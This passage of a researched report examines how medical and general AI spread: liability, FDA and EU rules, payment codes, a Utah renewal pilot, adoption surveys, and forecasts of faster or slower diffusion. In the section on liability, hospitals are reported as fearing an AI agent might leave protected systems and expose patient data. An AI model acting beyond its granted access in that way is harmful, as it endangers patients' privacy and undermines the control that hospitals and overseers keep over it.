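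The best evidence that legal risk can slow adoption comes from electronic health records. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker (2014), in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, compared American states before and after they made it easier to use electronic records in court. Hospitals were about a third less likely to adopt electronic records after such rules took effect. An AI flag in a patient's file, like an electronic record, creates evidence that the patient's lawyer could use.

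Liability can also increase demand for technology that prevents mistakes. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that inventors filed fewer medical device patents after American states limited malpractice liability. Doctors who have less to lose from an error have less reason to pay for a device that prevents it. Shielding doctors from AI lawsuits could therefore make them more willing to use AI while reducing demand for tools that catch errors.

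Legal fears haven't prevented fast adoption overall, but they may be one of several reasons doctors took up scribes and literature summaries faster than diagnostic software. The effect of these fears could change as claims arrive. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

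### What doctors, hospitals and developers want

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for the harm that results.

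This followed an October issue brief that gave doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA holds that whoever is best placed to understand and prevent a risk should be responsible for it. This is sensible for software faults, which doctors usually can't detect. It is harder to apply when the software works as advertised but a doctor ignores its stated limits, or when a hospital gives it incomplete data.

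Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their systems' performance, Bettelheim reports, because flaws are hard to find in software whose workings users can't see. AdvaMed, which represents American device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk. Each group therefore wants someone else to do more of the checking, which costs money regardless of who does it.

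AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have sharpened the dispute. Brian Anderson, who runs the industry group Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control agents and be responsible for them. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), he said hospitals were deeply concerned about agents in high-risk uses and feared that one might leave protected systems and expose patients' data. He added that healthcare providers are still the liable party in most states. His account is credible evidence of what hospitals tell him, but it includes no figures on how many have delayed or cancelled a purchase.

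### What counts as a medical device in the United States

American law generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition, including programs for administration and most electronic health records. Software that advises clinicians can also be exempt, but only if it does not analyse medical images or signals and lets clinicians review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

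An ambient scribe that only drafts notes generally needs no FDA authorisation, so a hospital can buy one as soon as a company has one to sell. Software that looks for bleeding on a brain scan does need authorisation. A doctor can also ask a general chatbot about a diagnosis, even though the FDA has never reviewed it for that purpose, because its maker doesn't market it as a diagnostic tool. A company with a narrower and perhaps better-tested medical product may have to wait longer to sell it.

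Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and high-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding review. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. Most English hospitals took much longer than that to start using chest X-ray software they had already agreed to adopt. But collecting the evidence for an application can take years.

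The FDA has made some of these rules easier to meet. Since the end of 2024, its guidance has described how companies can get advance approval for planned changes to AI software, so they don't need a new application for each one. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its guidance on software that advises doctors, including some programs that recommend a single option when only one is clinically appropriate.

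Generative AI fits this system poorly. A tool that detects strokes has one task, so a company can test it on scans with known answers. A chatbot can respond to almost any question, may word the same answer differently each time and can change when its supplier updates the underlying model. An FDA advisory committee discussed these problems in November 2024. Two years later the agency was still considering whether it needed a new framework for AI devices. The AMA wants oversight to depend on risk, so a tool that drafts a leaflet would get less scrutiny than one that changes a drug dose. The FDA can regulate only software that meets the legal definition of a device, so even a new framework would leave much of the AI in hospitals outside its control.

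### The European rules

The European Union applies several overlapping laws to medical AI.

| Law | Main effect on medical AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Most diagnostic software needs an independent assessment | Has applied since May 2021, with extra time for many older products |
| AI Act | Bans some uses, and sets duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems | In force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages |
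| Product Liability Directive | Makes software producers liable for defects without proof of negligence | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Before 2021, companies in the EU could certify much medical software themselves. The Medical Device Regulation put most software that informs diagnosis or treatment into a higher risk class, which needs approval from an independent organisation called a notified body. The AI Act adds requirements for this software, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. These were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. The AI Act's requirements therefore can't explain why diagnostic AI has spread slowly so far, although companies may already be paying to prepare for them.

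The new liability directive should help patients sue developers. According to *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, it covers software makers, and patients no longer have to prove a specific fault in the algorithm. A court can presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the patient still has to show that a defect was likely. The Commission dropped a separate proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025, so national law still governs most claims against doctors.

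European doctors have no settled standard for using AI. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that doctors can choose their methods but must take due care and tell patients about the particular risks of a new method. They don't have to guarantee that a device works, but they may struggle to show that they supervised a system properly when they can't see how it reached its answer.

### Paying for an eye test that needs no eye doctor

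Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations for people with diabetes. Many patients don't get them, partly because the examinations require a separate appointment with a specialist. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic do the test. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist, without a doctor having to interpret the images.

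In the trial supporting its application, 900 people with diabetes had the test at ten primary care sites. Among those with usable results, the software correctly identified 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and 91% of those who did not. The FDA received the application in January 2018 and authorised the product that April, the first AI system it had allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the results.

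Payment took much longer. American doctors bill insurers with numerical codes that an AMA panel maintains, and a new service needs a code, a price and insurers that agree to cover it. The code for autonomous eye testing, 92229, took effect in January 2021, almost three years after the FDA's decision. Medicare let its regional contractors set the price for the first year, then introduced a national rate of about $45 in 2022.

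The test wasn't widely used even after it had a billing code and a price. The insurance claims study that counted the use of AI devices found about 15,000 claims for this code by mid-2023, in a country where about 38 million people have diabetes. The database doesn't include every insurer, but even ten times as many tests would have reached fewer than one in 200 people with diabetes.

An example with invented costs suggests why. A camera costs a clinic $10,000, and each test costs $25 in staff time and software fees. If the clinic is paid $45 a test, it has $20 left to put toward the camera and needs 500 tests to recover its cost. A practice with 1,000 eligible patients could do that in a year, but one with 100 would need five years even if it tested every patient annually. The same payment can therefore be large enough for a big clinic and too small for the rural practice whose patients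 live furthest from an eye specialist.

Liability and poor performance are less convincing explanations for the test's limited use. The developer accepts legal responsibility for the software's diagnosis and carries malpractice insurance, which is roughly what the AMA now wants other AI companies to do. The test also increases the number of people examined. In a 2024 trial of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those whom doctors referred to a specialist. Even with approval, supporting evidence and a developer willing to accept liability, the test did not become common while clinics had little to gain from offering it.

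### Telehealth in 2020

The pandemic shows how quickly a technology can spread once payment rules change. Video calls had worked for years, but before 2020 Medicare generally paid for a video appointment only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic for it. In March 2020 it began paying for video appointments with patients at home anywhere in the country, at the same rate as in-person visits. The government also stopped penalising doctors for using ordinary video apps that didn't meet its privacy rules, and many states let doctors treat patients across state lines.

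Telehealth rose from 0.1% of Medicare primary care visits in February 2020 to 43.5% in April, according to the Department of Health and Human Services. Medicare paid for about 840,000 telehealth visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020. Telehealth spread this fast even though the video software had barely changed.

Demand had also changed, because patients were afraid of infection and many clinics had closed, so the rules don't explain the whole rise. By the end of 2023 Medicare's payment rules were still mostly in place, but only about 13% of patients who saw a doctor in a given quarter used telehealth, down from 47% in the spring of 2020. The pandemic probably explains most of the peak, while the rules explain much of the use that remained, which was still far above the 2019 level.

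Congress let many of these rules expire on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown. This is a cleaner test of their effect, because neither the technology nor patients' fear of infection changed much at the time. Researchers at Brown University found that telehealth visits in traditional Medicare fell by about a quarter in the first weeks. A permanent lapse would probably have a larger effect, since many clinics kept offering telehealth because they expected Congress to restore payment retroactively, which it did.

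Telehealth was an unusually easy case for this kind of reform, because doctors already had computers, patients had phones and a video appointment resembles an ordinary one. Even so, lasting use was uneven. In 2020 telehealth made up a third of Medicare visits to mental health specialists but only 3% of visits to other specialists, many of whom need to examine the patient. Chest X-ray software in England had funding and regulatory approval but still needed months of technical work. Better payment would probably help a finished, simple product such as the eye test spread faster, but do less for products that require hospitals to reorganise.

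### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting AI perform a task that normally requires a licensed professional. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose system can renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Patients pay about $4, answer questions about their health and either get a renewal or go to a human doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes opioids and other controlled drugs. A 2024 law made this possible by allowing the state to relax particular rules for companies testing AI under its supervision.

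Doctronic also obtained malpractice insurance that covers the AI system, so an injured patient has someone to claim from. Anderson sees this as a sign that technology companies may start to accept part of the liability, and said Utah was considering shared liability. At least one insurer was willing to cover the risk of a narrow task, but that doesn't show how much it would cost to insure an AI system that makes new diagnoses, because a renewal continues a treatment that a doctor has already chosen.

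Public reports have so far described the pilot's rules more than its effect on patients. Before the pilot began, Doctronic told regulators that its system's treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company ran that test itself, on a different task from the pilot's, and agreement with doctors doesn't show that patients did well. As of October 2026, the state was still testing the system. In *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, released in November, the AMA insists on a distinction between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine.

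Doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can work without prior review. Even if they found no serious errors in those 250 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2% (the upper end of the 95% range is about three divided by the number of cases). The checks would therefore catch a system that often made dangerous mistakes, but the state will have to follow patients long after the first 250 renewals to find rarer harms.

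## Is AI spreading through the economy faster than earlier technologies?

Generative AI reached working-age Americans sooner than the personal computer or the internet did, and about 61% of them use it. But workers spend only about 5% of their hours using it, and most studies have found little effect so far on pay, hours or productivity across the economy. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals, with about 25% using it in late October 2026. The share was about the same among health care businesses, although most other businesses need neither a regulator's approval nor a billing code to use AI.

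Most of the American figures come from two surveys. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask a nationally representative sample of people aged 18 to 64 about their own use, and Harvard's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* publishes their results.

| Measure (United States) | Latest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
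| Working-age adults who use generative AI | 60.8% | August 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Firms that used any kind of AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% | October 2026 |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 |
| Work hours saved by generative AI | 2.1% | August 2026 |

Comparisons with earlier technologies only make sense when they use the same measure of adoption. Comparing the share of people who have tried a chatbot with the share of factory machinery that ran on electricity would make AI adoption look much faster than it is.

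### Personal use compared with the PC and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, measured the years of adoption from each technology's first mass-market product, which was ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI and IBM's 1981 machine for the PC. By August 2024, nearly 40% of working-age Americans had used generative AI, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the PC had reached 20% after three, the earliest point researchers could measure.

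Generative AI's lead over the PC in speed of adoption is smaller at work. An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that workers had taken up generative AI "as fast as" the PC. The published version, which has higher estimates for late 2024, found that they had taken it up faster. The Harvard University tracker now estimates that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the PC took.

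That 44% is close to the 45.2% that Nordqvist (2026) reported for May 2026 in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*. By August the figure was 40.5%. Each survey has roughly 4,500 respondents, so a fall of almost five points is probably more than chance, but it could reflect a change in who answered. A similar dip misled people in 2025, when Census figures seemed to show large companies using less AI over the summer. Their use has since risen strongly. Use outside work showed no sign of slowing up to the second quarter of 2026, rising from 45.9% to 54.8% in a year, according to the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

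The comparison with the PC is accurate, but it favors AI because the IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Appel and colleagues list existing digital infrastructure among the reasons AI has spread so fast, and households and firms spent decades paying for that infrastructure. The comparison also depends on the starting date, as it did for electric cars. Banks were using machine learning to detect fraud long before 2022, so AI in the broad sense has taken much longer to reach its present level of use than ChatGPT has.

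### What the Census survey counts

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 firms at a time, out of a sample of 1.2 million. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. It then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", so that a firm using AI only to write advertisements or sort invoices would also count.

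The new wording nearly doubled the measured adoption rate. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) calculated that adoption under the old wording rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rate a little under 10%. The rate in the first survey with the new question was 17.3%. Manufacturing had the largest proportional jump (159%), which makes sense because a factory can use AI heavily in its office without using it in production. A chart that joins the two series would falsely show a burst of adoption in late 2025.

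From December 2025 to May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. About 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 14% in retail.

*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, has newer figures. The share of all firms using AI rose from 24.6% in early October 2026 to 25.0% by 1 November, while the share in health care and social assistance, which includes child care, fell from 27.6% to 25.3%. The sector's average lead over all firms shrank from 2.9 percentage points to 1.8 over the year. Nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, much as nursing homes trailed hospitals in electronic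 records.

The survey's wording changed again between those two readings. Since 19 October, the Census Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). An executive order required the new term, which seems to have made little difference to the national figure. Health care's three-point drop is harder to interpret, but the sector's figure had moved by as much between consecutive surveys earlier in the year.

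If AI adoption follows a logistic curve until every firm uses it, a rise from 17.3% to 25.0% of firms in just under a year implies a growth rate of about 0.49 per year. Going from 10% to 90% would then take about nine years, roughly as long as American hospitals took to adopt basic electronic records and about twice as long as Iowa's farmers took to adopt hybrid corn. If only half of firms ever use AI, going from 10% to 90% of that lower ceiling would take between six and seven years. One year of data isn't enough to tell which ceiling is right, but neither estimate makes AI look unusually fast among firms.

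### Why other surveys give much higher figures

In late 2025, the Census Bureau put AI adoption at 18%, while a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives put it at 78%. Allen attributes most of the gap to what each survey counts. The Census figure weights every firm equally, while the Atlanta figure weights firms by number of employees, so it estimates the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI.

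Weighting by employment matters because American firms are very unequal in size. Only 0.9% of them have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56% of the workforce. If they all used AI and no other firms did, the unweighted adoption rate would be about 1% and the weighted rate 56%. The unweighted rate is better for estimating how many businesses have changed, and the weighted rate for estimating how many workers might be affected.

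Census Bureau data suggest that weighting explains less of the gap than Allen thought. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), published a month after his note, used a supplement to the Bureau's survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. It found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore closes 14 points of a 60-point gap. The rest must come from differences in the questions, the samples and the people who answered. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report using AI, while some of the people who fill in the Census form don't know what their colleagues use. About 10% of Census respondents say they don't know.

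The Census survey appears to miss a lot of use. According to the supplement, firms where workers used AI for their tasks employed 41% of the workforce. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey from the same period, 41% of workers said they used generative AI. Both figures could be right only if practically every employee of those firms used it, which is very unlikely. Some employees use chatbots without telling their managers, and others may count a single question about a spreadsheet as using AI for work.

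Survey estimates of workers' AI use also depend on the question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Listing tasks reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. Gallup found 50% in February 2026, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). In the Gallup poll, only 13% used AI daily.

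The highest estimates of AI adoption by firms come from less representative samples. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software, so they cover only its customers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts Ramp's figure at 55.9% and also cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Payment records don't rely on people's memory, but they miss employees who use free tools.

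### Do firms do what they plan?

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. In a July 2026 working paper, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compared these forecasts with actual use. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%, according to TechInformed (2026). By late 2025 the forecasts were close, with just over 20% of firms expecting to use AI and about 21% using it two quarters later.

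Since then, firms may have underestimated how much they would use AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by November 25% were. Hospitals' plans for generative AI were about as accurate. These comparisons use totals, so planned and actual use could match even if many firms that planned to adopt AI didn't and others did instead. But they give little support to the idea that firms announce AI projects and then mostly fail to start them.

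Firms have been worse at predicting what AI will do for them than whether they will adopt it. The BEA paper found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. So the executives' forecasts of productivity gains, discussed below, deserve less trust than their adoption forecasts.

### How much work people do with AI

The share of working hours in which Americans use generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, according to the FRED Blog, then fell to 5.3% in August 2026. Workers estimated that generative AI saved them 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 and 2.2% a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Their estimate was 2.1% in August 2026.

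These averages include people who never use AI. On a 40-hour week, they come to about two hours of use (5.3%) and 50 minutes saved (2.1%) per worker. If the 40.5% of workers who use generative AI account for all of that, each uses it for about five hours a week and saves about two. The savings figures depend on people judging how long a task would have taken without AI, which is hard. Doctors with ambient scribes, for example, thought they had saved much more time than the software's logs showed.

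The time savings are also concentrated among a few workers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 55% of workers did not use AI even once a month. About 9% reported saving eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all hours saved. The average saving therefore describes few workers, and a forecast based on it depends heavily on whether that 9% grows.

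People who do the same job also differ a great deal in whether they use generative AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they regularly did, and then which they used generative AI for. They call use "widespread but shallow", because workers in many occupations use it, but in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half do. Use was least common in personal services and manual work. Bick and colleagues suggest that responsibility and liability may limit use where care or safety is involved.

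Most workers who use AI still do much of the task themselves. In a July 2026 poll of 1,106 employed adults by the research group Epoch AI, the share using AI ranged from 25% among those who maintain records to 57% among those who design software. Workers said they saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of those where it did most or all of it. Most firms that use AI also use it narrowly. In the Census supplement, 57% of them had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

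### What AI companies' own data show

AI companies can see what their customers do, so they don't have to rely on customers' memories. But they benefit commercially when the results show rapid growth, and outsiders can't check the underlying records. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for large employers. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

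The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. At organisations that were already customers in June 2025, it grew fourfold. Existing customers therefore account for about half of the increase, which counting adopters alone would have missed. But text is a poor measure of work, since a new version of the software may give longer answers. Use accelerated in every group of customers in early 2026, however long they had been using the product. This suggests that the product or the market changed, and not just that customers were gradually learning to use it.

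Chatterji and colleagues also compared American listed companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise with those that hadn't. The median buyer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the rest. Companies that had previously spent more per employee on administration, marketing and research were more likely to buy it, which fits the idea that AI depends on complementary investment. Among buyers, though, larger companies used it less per employee. Employees start using the software one by one, even when a contract covers the whole company.

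Early-career workers sent eight or nine more ChatGPT messages a week than the average user at the same company, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. The researchers couldn't calculate what share of each group used ChatGPT because they didn't know how many people the companies employed in each role.

Appel and colleagues analysed data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In 2025, businesses using Claude through a direct software connection handed it a task to complete in 77% of uses, compared with about half of conversations on the Claude website. Businesses connect AI to their own software mainly for work they want to automate, so the 77% is not typical of how office workers use chatbots. Cost seemed to matter less than the difficulty of giving the model the right information, which may require a firm to reorganise its data.

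Chat logs are an unreliable guide to who is using AI. Bick and colleagues note that classifiers assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers have jobs whose official task list includes it. A classifier that sees only the text may label both a lawyer revising a contract and a nurse rewriting a leaflet as editors. The companies' data also make AI use look more concentrated than it is, with the ten most common tasks accounting for 46% to 61% of use, compared with 22% in the survey.

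### Effects on hours, pay and productivity

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. The workers were in 11 occupations that seemed especially likely to be affected by AI, such as software development, teaching and journalism. The study compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. By 2024 chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time.

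Workers may have saved that time without any change in the records. A salaried employee who finishes a report early is usually paid for the same number of hours, and an employer who doesn't notice the time saved can't reward it. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains reached workers as higher pay. Chatbots also created new tasks for about 8% of workers. The study ends in 2024, when the tools were much weaker than they are now.

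Later evidence from employers is mostly consistent with this. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity over the past three years. Executives who used AI themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

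In the Census supplement, 2% of firms reported that AI had led them to cut jobs. Cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more business functions and had invested more in changing their operations. This is a correlation, but it suggests that effects on jobs may come with reorganisation rather than with chatbots alone.

Young workers are the main exception. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This can be consistent with small effects overall, because people that age are a small part of the workforce and firms can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss staff. Other causes, such as a general slowdown in hiring for software jobs, are hard to rule out.

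AI has produced larger gains in jobs that consist mostly of one kind of task. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that those with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among beginners. Few jobs are this uniform, and most workers use AI for only a few of their tasks.

The time savings that workers report in surveys are small enough to explain why national statistics have been slow to show a change. Even if American workers turned all of the 2.1% of hours they say they save into extra output, labour productivity would be about 2.1% higher than without generative AI. That is a little over half a percentage point a year over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next, so the gain would be hard to detect.

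## Would more capable AI overcome the obstacles to its own adoption?

More capable AI would probably shorten delays caused by work it could do itself, such as connecting software, filling in safety forms and learning how an office operates. It would do less about delays caused by laws, reluctant patients and managers, or jobs that require physical work. People who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years and people who expect it to take decades mostly disagree about how much of the delay is work that AI could do. The answer also depends on the industry, because a software company can give a project to AI agents without asking anyone's permission, while a nursing home usually can't.

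### The normal-technology argument

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as those did.

They start from the premise that a new ability affects the economy only after companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around them. They add that the speed of these changes depends on how fast people, organisations and laws adapt, and that better AI doesn't make them adapt much faster. If this is right, the economic effects will be slow "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

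In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divided the process into four stages, each with its own limits on speed.

| Stage | Example from software | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same few ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Unreliability, and the work of finishing a product after a good demonstration |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Learning how to use the tools, and safety |
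| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan said that adaptation is the slowest stage and has barely begun, even among software engineers. He expects companies that market AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers to be disappointed, as factory owners were when they hoped electric power would be a drop-in replacement for the steam engine.

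Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of statistics to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old types of models. They think safety is a major reason, because a complex model is harder to test for every situation in which it will be used, and they cite Epic's disappointing sepsis model as an example. Regulators such as the FDA also enforce this caution.

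Developers also learn slowly when errors can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because companies could expand their road tests only as fast as safety allowed.

Safety may not be the only reason agencies still use old statistical models. Simple models often predict people's behaviour about as well as complex ones, so an agency has little to gain from switching. Safety-critical fields also include many tasks that aren't dangerous. Doctors adopted ambient scribes quickly, while their use of AI for diagnosis rose slowly, so the safety argument works better for particular tasks than for medicine as a whole.

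### The remote-employee argument

People who expect faster change often accept that most technologies spread slowly, but they think sufficiently capable AI would be more like a new employee than a new machine. A firm can hire a remote bookkeeper without rebuilding its office. It gives her a login, and she learns how the firm works by reading files and asking colleagues.

In his December 2025 essay *Thoughts on AI progress*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that slow diffusion is an excuse for AI's missing abilities. He expected an AI as able as a human worker to be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. He also argued that employers can't be sure a new hire will be good, whereas every copy of a proven AI worker would be equally good. Patel still expects a delay, because he thinks current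 systems lack the ability to learn on the job as people do. In June 2025 he guessed that AI had an even chance of gaining that ability by 2032.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described AI that could do weeks of work through a screen and keyboard. He listed obstacles such as slow experiments, missing data, laws and human reluctance, but expected the AI to find ways around many of them over time. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he accepted that some firms would take years to adopt AI, so he allowed one to five years for it to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs, although he expected AI to be able to do most jobs sooner than that. He added that start-ups would either help slow firms adopt AI or take their customers. Amodei sells AI to businesses, so he has a commercial interest in this forecast and unusually good information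 about demand.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, counts AI as readily able to do a task if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year of prioritising them. This definition allows for a delay, but it assumes organisations are willing to make the changes. Hospitals in one English network had a grant and a national deadline for chest X-ray software, and still took 18 months from the fund's launch.

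In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander estimates how long it will take to go from AI that could do 90% of office and other knowledge jobs to AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Companies adopted computers slowly partly because they had to find IT staff, security experts and specialist software. He argues that AI could supply all of these itself and even plan the training of its human colleagues. He considers regulation a very strong argument for slower adoption, and it accounts for almost all of the probability he puts on delays longer than ten years.

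Alexander's middle estimate of ten years is closer to Narayanan's "couple of decades" than one might expect from the argument between their camps. But Alexander counts from when AI can do nearly every knowledge job, while Narayanan thinks today's models already have much of the economic potential and that the slow part, adoption, is under way.

### Does AI need its own kind of factory?

How well the comparison with electric motors holds depends on what the new technology saves. A motor attached to the old shafts mainly saved coal, a tiny part of a factory's costs, so the large gains had to wait for new buildings. Wages are a far larger share of costs in most offices and hospitals, so an AI that could do a whole job would pay for itself without any redesign, even if redesign would later bring larger gains. Reorganisation matters much more for an AI that does a third of everyone's job, because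 the employer has to rearrange the remaining two-thirds before saving anything.

AI still resembles the partial helper in most work, but it is improving quickly. AI systems completed 16.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, up from 2.5% in October 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). The index, from the research charity Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests whether AI can complete entire online freelance projects. These results may overstate how well an AI would do as an employee, because the client has already written down what they want and there is no workplace to learn. On the other hand, the index gives no credit for a nearly complete project that a person could finish in ten minutes.

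Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so AI would have to learn it separately in each place. New employees have to do the same, and most of them learn it within months. Whether unwritten knowledge delays AI by months or by decades depends mainly on whether AI can learn by asking and watching, and better AI could gain that ability without any change in the organisation.

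Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a firm can give it those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably, someone has to check all its work.

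However, small gains in reliability can make a large practical difference. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an error at any of them spoils the result. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of jobs correctly. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Agents could therefore be nearly useless to firms for years and then become useful after one or two more improvements. Of the barriers that Narayanan says laboratories won't solve, reliability and unwritten knowledge look like the two that better AI is most likely to reduce.

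### Agents that do the integration work

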